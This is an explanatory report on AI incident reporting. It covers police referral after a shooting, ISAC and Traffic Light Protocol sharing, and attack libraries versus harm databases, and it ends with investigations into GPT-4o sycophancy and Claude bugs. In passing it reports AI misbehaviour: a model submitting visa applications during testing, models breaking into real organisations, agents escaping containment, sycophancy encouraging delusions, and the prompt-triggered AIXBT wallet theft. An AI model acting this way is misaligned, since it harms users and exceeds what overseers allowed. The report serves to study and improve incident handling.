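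Most of the inquiry is instead taking place through the courts. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors added 30 in September, The New York Times (2026) reported. The province sued on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without that history, the public cannot judge how clear the warning was in June 2025.

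### Where to set the threshold for calling the police

The argument for a lower threshold for police referral is that the company may be the only one that knows about a threat, and a ban does not stop the user from attacking someone. Police can also combine a weak warning with information the company lacks, such as earlier visits to the home or a firearms licence.

However, most people who write about violence never commit any. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that reporting users too readily could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. A false report can also leave someone with a police record, and people who expect their conversations to reach the police may stop confiding in a chatbot, or anyone else. In Canada, the Charter of Rights and Freedoms also protects people from unreasonable searches by the state. A company is not the state, but when it reads conversations and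 volunteers them to the police, the effect on the user is similar.

Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that in one year reviewers confirm 10,000 accounts with disturbing talk of violence, and that ten of those users will go on to attack someone.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People reported to the police | 100 | 2,000 |
| Future attackers among them | 3 | 8 |
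| Everyone else | 97 | 1,992 |

The looser threshold identifies five more attackers but exposes 1,895 more people to a needless police inquiry. If police stop one in four of the attackers reported to them, that is about 1,500 extra false reports for each additional attack prevented. Many people would accept that to prevent a school shooting, provided a false report leads to a polite visit and not an armed raid.

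The result depends on police keeping up with the extra work. With the strict threshold, they stop 0.75 attacks a year on average (a quarter of three). With the looser threshold they receive 2,000 reports and might give each one less attention. If they stopped only one in twenty of the attackers reported to them, they would prevent 0.4 attacks a year, fewer than with the strict threshold. The looser threshold prevents more attacks only if police still stop more than about 9% of the attackers reported to them. Better evidence in each report, and a contact who knows how to read it, may therefore matter as much as the number of reports.

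Nobody outside OpenAI can put real figures in this table. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, with 620 for information other than content, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. It also lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, but not how often OpenAI itself chose to call the police about violence. O'Leary promised to work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", and publishing the number of referrals and how many the police found useful would be a reasonable start.

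Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs an AI safety organisation in Canada, told the agency that the bill's effect depends on how the government works out the details. One important detail is the threshold for calling the police.

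### Users in distress

The steps that work against a hacker are poorly suited to a teenager who discloses suicidal thoughts. There is no network of accounts to uncover and no reason to hide how detection works. The teenager would benefit from knowing what the company will do about the disclosure and whom it will tell.

OpenAI handles users in distress differently. ChatGPT gives them local crisis lines and encourages them to talk to professionals or people they trust. If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI may alert the parent when its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, sharing only what the parent needs to keep the child safe. In April 2026 it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

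Reviewers cannot always tell which procedure a person belongs in, and some people belong in both. Van Rootselaar, for example, was a danger to others and died by suicide. A ban takes a tool away from a hacker, but if the person is in a crisis, it also stops the company from seeing whether they get worse. They may come back under a new account, where staff would not see their history.

One alternative is to restrict the account without closing it. ChatGPT could refuse to discuss weapons with the user but keep offering crisis support, and a trained reviewer could check the case again after a few weeks. However, the company would be monitoring a named person's private conversations for longer, and it might be serving someone who is planning a murder. If a user has described a plan to kill, the company should tell the police whatever happens to the account. For the much larger group whose messages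 are dark but vague, a restricted account with follow-up seems better than a ban with none.

An account review can also miss the model's part in what happened. If ChatGPT's replies deepened a user's despair, the incident is at least partly a malfunction, and banning the user leaves the fault in place for the next user. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes new tests of how ChatGPT responds in simulated long conversations about mental health. It also reports that a California court has brought several mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT into a single proceeding.

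## Sharing incident information within a restricted circle

A developer that discovers a new jailbreak, or a new way in which its model harms people, has to decide which outsiders to tell. Computer security has long used information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) for this, which circulate warnings only among their members. The US government has planned an ISAC for AI since July 2025, and the largest AI developers already share information among themselves in a similar way.

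### How an ISAC works

ISACs grew out of a 1998 presidential directive that encouraged America's critical industries to pool what they knew about attacks. Most serve a single industry, such as banking, health care or water supply. Companies apply to join, staff check that they belong to the industry, and members usually pay a fee.

Suppose ransomware hits a hospital. Its security team sends the ISAC the address of the attackers' server, the hashes of their files and an account of how they got in. The ISAC's analysts remove the hospital's name, any patient data and details of its network, and compare the report with others. They then send members an alert, and other hospitals add the address and hashes to their firewalls and search their logs for them, without needing to know which hospital the attackers hit.

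The hospital would otherwise have good reasons to keep quiet. A report could expose poor security to regulators and patients' lawyers, and competitors who exchange information risk breaking antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these risks. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), companies may share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with the federal government, and the Act shields specified kinds of monitoring and sharing from liability. It also exempts such sharing from antitrust law and protects what companies give the government from disclosure under freedom-of-information requests.

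Congress has recently renewed the Act only for short periods, and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

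Companies have already lost a related protection. Government and industry participants in a federal council used to have legal protection when they discussed incidents in its meetings, but the council's replacement does not offer it. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, objects in the group's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* that executives had relied on that protection to speak candidly.

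### The Traffic Light Protocol

Most security teams mark their warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), currently version 2.0. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, defines four official labels in its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, with AMBER+STRICT as a tighter form of AMBER.

| Label | Who may have the information | When the source may use it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people present at a meeting | Nobody can act on it effectively without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved |
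| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | As for AMBER, when the source wants to exclude clients |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | Acting on it takes support from others, but spreading it beyond the organisations involved carries risk to privacy, reputation or operations |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through publicly accessible channels | It would help raise awareness in that community |
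| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | It carries minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

Under TLP, "clients" are people or bodies that receive cybersecurity services from the organisation. If the source does not define the "community", recipients should take it to mean the cybersecurity and defence community. Sharing more widely than the label allows requires the source's explicit permission. FIRST does not treat TLP as a formal classification scheme, so people follow the labels mainly because those who ignore them stop receiving warnings.

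Under the default definitions, a warning to psychiatrists about an AI incident has to carry the CLEAR label, because psychiatrists are neither clients nor members of the cybersecurity community.

### The AI-ISAC and the developers' own circle

The White House called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would set it up to coordinate intelligence about AI threats across critical infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, could describe only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. DHS does not appear to have launched the centre by early December.

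Meanwhile, the government has set up other groups. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that in July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities. The White House's AI task force has since taken up incident reporting, but public discussion of the task force has left out CISA, the agency that already works with infrastructure operators. Experts quoted in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) thought this could make the work harder.

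In January 2025, CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a voluntary guide to sharing AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency and its industry partners. It deals with cybersecurity, so it gives little help to a company whose model has harmed users without any attack.

The most active circle for AI is private. In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to share information about serious risks to national security and public safety. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information: exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning; threats, meaning attempts to get into models or manipulate them; and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help make biological weapons or to act autonomously.

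Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has also used the arrangement to develop test datasets and guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Three members now also use it to share information for detecting Chinese competitors that copy their models through distillation, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

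This is more than DHS has done, but outsiders can't tell how much more, because the Forum publishes no count of reports and no example of a jailbreak that one member blocked because another had shared it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) called the details of implementation and use "unclear", and the Forum's later updates clarify only some of them. The Forum plans to test sharing with other frontier AI companies.

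### Two reports on the same form

Two hypothetical cases illustrate which incidents suit sharing within a restricted circle. In one, a developer finds a jailbreak that gets its model to explain how to make a toxin. In the other, a developer finds that in very long conversations its model agrees with users who believe that strangers are following them.

| Field | Jailbreak | Encouraging delusions |
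|---|---|---|
| Category in the Forum's agreement | Exploitable flaw | No clear match |
| Indicator | The prompt, its common variants, and the email addresses and payment details behind the accounts | None |
| Actor | One operator with 12 linked accounts | None, since the users are the people harmed |
| What a recipient can block | The operator's other accounts and similar prompts | Nothing |
| What else a recipient can do | Test its own models | Test its own models in long simulated conversations |
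| Label | AMBER+STRICT | CLEAR |
| Who most needs it | Security teams at other developers | Users, their families, doctors and researchers |

A security team at another developer can use the first record within minutes. The team can search its accounts for the same payment details and add the prompt to its tests the same day. AMBER+STRICT is a sensible label because the developers have many business clients, and a working prompt that reached all of them would soon leak.

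Other developers in the circle could still use the second report to test their models. But the form has no place for details they would need, such as how long the conversations were and how often the problem occurred. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that safety failures can show where a developer's precautions break down, which is a reason to share them even when there is nothing to block.

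Doctors need the second report more than developers do because they can't easily see the pattern themselves. Suppose the model has 500 million users and deepens the delusions of one in 100,000 of them, or 5,000 people. If there were a million doctors and each of these users saw a different one, 995,000 doctors would see no case. A doctor who saw one would have little reason to ask about a chatbot. The developer, with its logs and complaints, may be the only party able to see that the cases are related.

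The second report fits the TLP's criterion for CLEAR, minimal risk of misuse, well because a stranger can't do much harm by knowing that a model agrees with frightened people. But the developer could also justify RED or AMBER, since both allow a source to consider the reputation of the organisations involved. That criterion makes sense for a hospital attacked by criminals, which might not warn others if doing so would embarrass it, but it also gives a company whose own product caused the harm an acceptable reason to tell nobody.

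### Candour and concealment

The argument for a closed circle is strongest when members are competitors. The Frontier Model Forum argues in its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, that sharing loses its value if members fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or losing ground to rivals. It therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, so that telling a competitor about a problem doesn't trigger a legal reporting deadline.

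Members also benefit from what the others share. If each of the six finds ten jailbreaks a year, and every jailbreak works on all six models, pooling them lets each member learn of 60 instead of ten. A company has much less to gain by reporting a malfunction, especially if plaintiffs might later use the report in court, and without confidentiality it may not write one.

One reply to the Forum is that a legal duty to report can depend only on the event, regardless of whether anyone shared it. If a death is reportable, the company has to report it whether or not it has told its competitors, so joining a sharing group adds nothing to its reporting duties. The Forum's worry is more persuasive for near misses and early warning signs, which it wants to leave to voluntary channels because they fall below the threshold for a formal report.

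But the delusion case shows that an early warning sign can fit neither side of that division. Before anyone dies, such a case is unlikely to meet a legal threshold such as California's, which concentrates on catastrophic risks. It also falls outside the Forum's voluntary channel, or at best on its edge, because although the agreement covers flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality", every example involves somebody trying to defeat the safeguards. A model that acts on its own against instructions would fit the agreement better, since model autonomy is one of the capabilities of concern.

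The Forum also restricts how members use shared information. Its nine permitted purposes include threat detection, safety research, model evaluations and internal safety guidance, but not warning the public. If one member learned through the Forum that another member's model was encouraging delusions, the list would apparently not allow it to tell doctors. The model's developer could still publish its own findings, but it also has the most to lose from doing so.

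Critics can therefore reasonably say that companies could use a closed circle to keep malfunctions from the public. There is no public evidence that the Forum's members have done this, and its narrow scope makes it less likely, since a company has no need to tell its rivals about an embarrassing malfunction. The more realistic danger is that governments treat the circle as the place to report AI incidents, and nobody builds a channel for the incidents it doesn't cover.

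A malfunction seems to have drawn the US government's attention to the problem. In October 2026 its task force told AI labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the task force's first action to a model that submitted visa applications while Anthropic was testing it. In November the task force discussed national reporting standards and ways for infrastructure operators to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it adopted no rule, as THE Journal's *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) noted.

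### Confidential reports with public summaries

NASA's near-miss scheme gets candid reports by removing reporters' names, while still disclosing the problems they describe. Pilots are also more willing to report because NASA does not regulate aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It lists decisions that designers of an AI scheme would face, including whether to use a regulator or another agency and whether reporters should be anonymous.

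NASA's anonymized incident reporting system for pilots would be hard to copy directly, because there are many thousands of pilots and only a handful of leading AI developers. Removing the company's name from a summary hides very little if the summary describes a popular chatbot with a voice mode and a new memory feature. Anonymity would work better for individual employees, or for the hospitals, banks and schools that use AI systems, because there are enough of them that any one is hard to identify. This is a reason for an AI-ISAC to admit organizations that use AI as well as companies that build it.

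Splitting the report is more practical for a developer than withholding its own name. TLP allows this because a sender can mark where the text covered by a label ends. In the delusion case, the CLEAR part would describe the behaviour, the affected versions, the length of conversation at which it appears, the warning signs for families and doctors, and what the company has done. The restricted part would give other developers details of the training method, while users' conversations would stay with the company or go to an investigator bound by confidentiality. Membership bodies can publish too. Gate 15's *Weekly Security Sprint EP 173. Information Sharing, Strategies, and AI* (2026) lists a quarterly security bulletin marked CLEAR from the water industry's ISAC and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

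OpenAI has gone further towards openness. On 16 September 2026 it published a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what its developer intended. The framework covers behaviour in training and in use, including unauthorised actions and failures that cast doubt on the company's published safety claims. An example can qualify without harm or evidence of a broad pattern, so near misses count, as they do in aviation. OpenAI cautions that individual reports don't show how often the behaviour occurs. Whether a model that encourages delusions would qualify probably depends on what OpenAI had claimed about its safety. OpenAI itself applies the criteria.

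A company that writes both halves of a divided report will be tempted to make the public half vague. Fixed headings and a publication deadline, say 30 days after the restricted report, would make this harder. The receiving body could also compare the two halves before publication and ask about anything doctors would need that the public half leaves out. It would need staff who understand mental health as well as network security, and a centre designed only for threat intelligence would have no reason to hire them.

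## Attack case libraries and general harm databases

Companies and researchers outside the sharing circles learn about AI incidents mainly from public collections. MITRE ATLAS is a library of attacks that describes each case as a sequence of steps by an attacker. The AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, record who was harmed, by what system, and according to which reports.

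### What each collection accepts

MITRE, the American non-profit that also runs the CVE catalogue, bases its ATLAS library on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security teams (MITRE, 2024). The library divides an attack into tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (the methods). The July 2026 data file defines 16 tactics, including initial access, persistence and exfiltration, which means getting stolen data out (MITRE ATLAS, *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, 2026). Each case has fields for the attacker, the target and the date, and a label that marks it as a real incident or an exercise, but no field for the people harmed.

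ATLAS is small. Trend Micro, a security company that contributed a case, counted 31 accepted case studies between 2020 and May 2025. EC-Council, which trains security staff, put the total at 57 in August 2026. Much of the growth came from a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the project helped add more than 20 cases.

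The harm databases have broader entry rules, which Sidhu and colleagues compare.

| Collection | What qualifies | Where entries come from |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack involving an AI system, or a realistic demonstration of one | Security companies and researchers, subject to MITRE's acceptance |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated | Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it |
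| AIAAIC Repository | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | Includes submissions from the public |
| OECD monitor | Harm resulting from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, with possible future harm filed separately as a "hazard" | Software that collects and classifies news stories |

In March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). In May its director counted 6,173 reports (McGregor (2026), *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). The MIT tracker reclassifies these same records, so a trend that appears in both is only one piece of evidence.

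### A theft in both formats

AIXBT was an AI agent that posted commentary on cryptocurrency markets and controlled a wallet. On 18 March 2025, someone got into its dashboard and queued two fraudulent prompts, and the agent sent away 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,200. This account comes from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, which relies on a single news report. The OECD monitor has its own record, *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), with a summary written by AI.

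An analyst could describe the same theft in ATLAS as three steps. The attacker enters the dashboard (initial access), queues prompts that make the agent use its payment tool (execution), and takes the money (impact). The table compares this hypothetical entry with the two real records.

| Fact | ATLAS format | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker used the dashboard | A step of its own | In the description | In the summary |
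| Prompts triggered the payment | A step of its own | In the description | In the summary |
| Who did it | An "actor" field, here unknown | No field | No field |
| Who was harmed | Only the target, AIXBT | The agent, its users and its investors | "Business" |
| Kind of harm | Part of the last step | Financial loss, in the description | Economic and reputational |
| What the operators did afterwards | No field | Not recorded | Security upgrades and new keys, in the summary |

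The ATLAS version is the most useful to somebody who runs a similar agent, because they can go through the steps and check whether their own dashboard would let a stranger queue a payment. However, it omits the harm to investors. The harm databases record that harm, or at least the kind of loss, but describe the method only in a paragraph of text, where a search for similar attacks may miss it.

The AI Incident Database names the account 0xhungusman as AIXBT's deployer, whereas The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes 0rxbt as speaking for the operators. If 0xhungusman was the attacker, this record has the same oddity as the database's record on Meta, where Allmendinger and colleagues found hackers listed as deployers. The database's form has no place for an attacker, which makes this mistake more likely.

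Neither format handles the main dispute about the case well. The maintainer blamed unauthorised access to the company's infrastructure and denied that anyone had tricked the agent. The agent's own account posted that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon", according to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*. The agent's statements are unreliable, since it also gave the loss as only 30 ETH, but the cause affects what needs fixing. If the operators normally gave the agent its orders through the dashboard, the agent followed instructions from the proper channel and the failure was an ordinary break-in. If the prompts had to manipulate the model into sending the money, the model needs attention too. An ATLAS analyst would have to decide whether to list prompt injection among the techniques. The OECD's software described the theft as "a malfunction or misuse", which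 leaves the question open.

All three versions also omit how the attacker got into the dashboard and whether anything limited the size of a payment, the details an investigator would most want to know.

### A number plate on a shirt

In 2021 David and Paula Knight, of Surrey, were fined for driving their van in a bus lane in Bath, more than 120 miles away. The photograph showed a woman walking in the lane in a top that read "KNITTER", with her bag strap covering part of the word. The camera system had matched it to the Knights' number plate, KN19 TER. The Drive's *Driver Fined After Traffic Camera Thinks Pedestrian’s Shirt Is a License Plate* (2021) reports that the fine had gone up because nobody answered the first letter, and that the official who took the couple's call began to tell Paula Knight off, then looked at the picture and burst out laughing. The council dropped the fine.

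ATLAS has no category for the case of the woman whose clothing a bus lane camera read as a number plate, because MITRE defines all 16 tactics by what "the adversary" is doing. The actor field would be empty or would name the woman, who was only out for a walk. A case would fit ATLAS if a man printed his neighbour's number plate on a shirt and walked along bus lanes to get the neighbour fined. The camera would make the same error in both cases, and the council could prevent both by having someone check that the photograph contains a vehicle.

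The general database includes the case but gets some facts wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 171* describes the person fined as a Bath resident wearing the shirt. The only report attached to the record, from The Drive, makes clear that the Knights live in Surrey and that the shirt belonged to a stranger. A later version of the record dates the incident to 18 October 2021, the day *Couple fined after bus lane camera photographs text on woman's top* (Shah, 2021) appeared in the Independent, but Bath's officials said it happened in June. Someone using the database to measure how long such errors go unnoticed would be off by about four months.

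These errors matter little for a bus lane fine, but the same kind of failure can be dangerous. *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026), by the Institute for Justice, an American group that campaigns on the issue, describes a case in Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026. A camera misread a plate, and police held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the car. A safety investigator would want to compare such cases with the Bath one, but a library that admits only attacks would include none of them.

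### Whether to use one form or two

"Mind the Gap" called attempts to adapt existing reporting systems "doomed to fail". An article on the OECD's site, *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, draws on the same collaboration but is more conciliatory. It does not necessarily represent the OECD's views.

Its argument starts from what a security team has to decide. If a facial recognition camera fails to register people with certain features as human, the report mainly needs to record the people affected, the harm and the faulty system. If burglars learn to alter their faces so that a home security camera ignores them, whoever handles the report also needs to know how easy the alteration is, how many people know the trick, how common the camera is, and whether other products share its components. They need these facts to decide whether to warn the public, but the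 OECD's common reporting framework has no fields for this information.

The article proposes two possible remedies. The framework could gain a security extension, with extra fields that reporters fill in only for security incidents. Or it could flag security incidents and leave them to a parallel process that stays compatible with the main one. Both options need a clear way to move a case from safety to security, since an apparent accident may reveal a vulnerability.

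It also warns against making either community use the other's form. Security people become frustrated with a form that ignores adversaries, but if they demand detailed attack documentation for a human rights complaint or a robot injury, they risk obscuring the facts that matter. The article compares such cases to a leaf of lettuce, which can kill somebody even though nobody attacked the food supply.

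The extension seems better for mixed-cause incidents because it keeps the attack and the flaw in one record. A parallel process might send the exploit to one office and the design fault to another, with nobody responsible for reading them together. But the extension would put attack details in a record meant for wide circulation, so the extra fields would need tighter access than the rest. In the AIXBT case, those fields would prompt somebody to ask how the attacker reached the dashboard. They would never appear in the record of the Knights' fine.

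Either remedy depends on someone deciding whether there was an attacker, and the article shows how easily that decision can go wrong. It sorts six well-known cases into accidental and "Intentional (caused by an attacker)", and puts the "Jewish baby strollers" image results in the intentional column. The AI Incident Database's title for that case describes the results only as "allegedly" coming from a hate campaign, and the intent is still unclear. A field that allowed "suspected" as well as "yes" and "no" would let a reporter open the security questions without having to decide whether there was an attacker.

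### How the databases record intent

ATLAS doesn't need an intent field, since every case has an attacker or someone acting as one. The AI Incident Database applies MIT's causal labels, mostly by machine. It codes the AIXBT theft as caused by a human and intentional, and the number plate error as caused by AI and unintentional. Both classifications look right, but neither has a confidence level. The database's scheme for technical causes does separate "known" causes from "potential" ones. For the bus lane camera, it lists four potential failures, including a badly set threshold, and no known ones.

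Researchers have rarely measured how well coders agree, and MIT's test covered only ten incidents. The database's editors host several classification schemes because they expect reasonable people to classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the schemes covers the whole database, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports contain only the basic fields.

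Machine classification can also fail on plain facts. The summary of OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* reports that AI agents hacked outside companies and caused security breaches, but the monitor labels the record a hazard on the grounds that no actual harm is described. The software seems to have classified the article, which was mainly about regulation and future dangers, rather than the event behind it. Anyone counting the monitor's incidents would miss these break-ins unless another article about them received a different label.

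### Who notices what

Researchers' interests shape the contents of ATLAS. Although EC-Council describes all 57 case studies as "real-world", MITRE labels eight of the 13 numbered CS0042 to CS0054 as exercises. Four of those eight concern one AI agent, OpenClaw, and date from 25 January to 3 February 2026. This cluster mostly reflects how many researchers were examining OpenClaw, though the product may well have been insecure.

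Even the label "incident" covers very different events. One of the five incidents was prototype malware carrying a prompt injection that did not work on the models tested. Another was malicious code in an Amazon coding assistant, which reached customers but failed to run because of a syntax error. In a case labeled an "exercise", a researcher published a poisoned add-on for OpenClaw that 16 real users downloaded and ran in eight hours, though it only warned them. MITRE also rates each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, which helps readers set aside methods that attackers are not yet known to use.

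Companies that are attacked often prefer not to publicise it. MITRE runs a separate channel where trusted contributors exchange anonymised incidents (CTID, 2024), so some of the real attacks missing from the public library may be there.

The harm databases reflect what journalists choose to cover. The bus lane story spread because it was funny. *The Camera That Mistook a Woman’s Jumper for a Car* (2021), by the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, recounts that the commissioner heard it as a "whimsical aside" at a conference. Newspapers have no photograph worth printing when a driver is wrongly fined because a camera confused an 8 with a B. Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, warns that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported.

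The fear of lawsuits keeps malfunctions in particular out of sight, whereas companies cooperate more readily on attacks, as McGregor points out.

### Numbers that neither kind can supply

Neither attack case libraries nor harm databases show what proportion of AI incidents involve an attacker. In ATLAS the proportion is close to 100% by design, and in a harm database it depends on what gets reported. Suppose there are 10,000 malfunctions and 1,000 attacks in a year, and journalists cover 1% of the malfunctions and 10% of the attacks. The database receives 100 of each, so attacks appear to be half of all incidents when they are really 9%. If journalists then cover 20% of the attacks, the apparent share rises to two thirds, even though the number of incidents hasn't changed. The percentages used for triage earlier, from In-Q-Tel's 5% upwards, all have this problem, so a responder should try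 several starting figures.

ATLAS can't show how often attacks succeed either, because failed attempts rarely become case studies. It also can't show which systems attackers prefer. Krawczyk and colleagues repeat a finding, based on 89 attack scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, that convolutional neural networks, used mainly for images, are among the most attacked models. That could be simply because researchers have long used image models to demonstrate attacks. Krawczyk and colleagues also cite a breakdown of 500 attacks from a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset", in which 53.6% targeted the model itself. ATLAS had only 57 case studies in August 2026, so the breakdown can't describe its cases.

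Growth in harm is just as hard to measure, because more entries in a harm database may mean more harm, more AI use or more reporters covering it. McGregor wants researchers to track exposure alongside harm, as with driverless cars, where total crashes can rise while crashes per mile fall. For most AI systems nobody publishes the equivalent of miles driven, but the operator often has it. McGregor argues that governments, as heavy users of AI, have their own reasons to collect data on malfunctions. Bath council, for example, knows how many bus lane fines its cameras trigger and how many it cancels after a complaint. Dividing the second number by the first would give at least a minimum error rate, which can't be worked out from newspaper stories about individual mistakes.

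## Investigating failures that had no attacker

With an error rate, Bath council would know how often its cameras make mistakes, but it would need a safety investigation to find out why. When an AI model fails, investigators try to reproduce the behaviour, find out when it began and compare versions of the model. They then trace the fault to the model's training, its instructions or its infrastructure (the computers and software that run it), and ask why tests and staff missed it.

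OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports an investigation into a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports one into a period when Claude gave poor answers. In July 2026, Anthropic also searched its test records and found that its models had broken into three real organisations. Each company investigated itself and decided what to publish.

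### Reproducing the fault

Users began complaining about Claude's answers in August 2025, and Anthropic eventually found three separate bugs. A routing bug sent some requests to servers configured for a different version of the service. A misconfiguration put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. A bug in the compiler that translates the model's code for Google's chips sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

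When the routing bug began on 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. An engineer who sent 100 random test requests would have had about a 45% chance (0.992¹⁰⁰) that none went to a wrong server. Claude also often recovers from a single mistake, so even a misrouted request could produce a good answer. But some users had several requests misrouted in a row, because the system tended to send their follow-up messages to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

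The compiler bug was even harder to diagnose. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but went back to the older code for that model as a precaution.

A security team might have taken the stray Chinese characters as a sign of tampering. It would have searched for unauthorised logins and file changes and presumably found none, since Anthropic's own engineers had made the changes. That result could close a security case, but the engineers would still have had to find out what caused the characters to appear.

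### Finding when it began

Security responders date a break-in from the intruder's first entry. When there is no intruder, investigators compare the dates of complaints with the dates of the company's approved changes, which look legitimate in an access log.

This was easy for GPT-4o because the fault came with a known update. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and by Sunday 27 April could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

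Anthropic's bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. On 29 August, a routine change to the system that spreads requests across servers made the routing bug much more common. Complaints rose the same day, but nobody connected them to the change at first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August, 20 times the original share. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished installing the fix on 18 September.

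The compiler bug existed for at least eight months before it did noticeable harm. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for an occasional dropped word, and the workaround also hid a deeper flaw in the compiler. Engineers removed the workaround on 26 August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause of the dropped words. Investigators who asked only what had changed in August could have restored the workaround and left the flaw in place. Anthropic stopped using the faulty operation and began working with the compiler's developers on a repair.

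### Comparing versions

After a break-in, responders can compare a machine with a clean copy and treat any file that differs without explanation as suspect. That comparison finds little when the company made every difference on purpose, so investigators have to compare how the versions behave instead.

Testing a suspected cause takes little work when it is part of a model's instructions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line, added on 16 April 2026, that told the model to keep its messages short. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each one, using a broader set of tests than they had run before release. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

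Comparing changes to training is much more expensive. The GPT-4o update combined more than three, including one that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To separate the effects of even three changes, OpenAI would have to train eight versions, one for each combination.

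OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report such a comparison. The evidence is weaker than in the goblin case, where OpenAI showed that one reward scored the odd answers higher. It was still enough to justify the rollback, which didn't require knowing which change caused the problem.

### Why the tests passed

After a break-in, a security team asks why its sensors missed the intruder. Similarly, a safety investigator asks why the tests, and the people who acted on their results, missed the problem.

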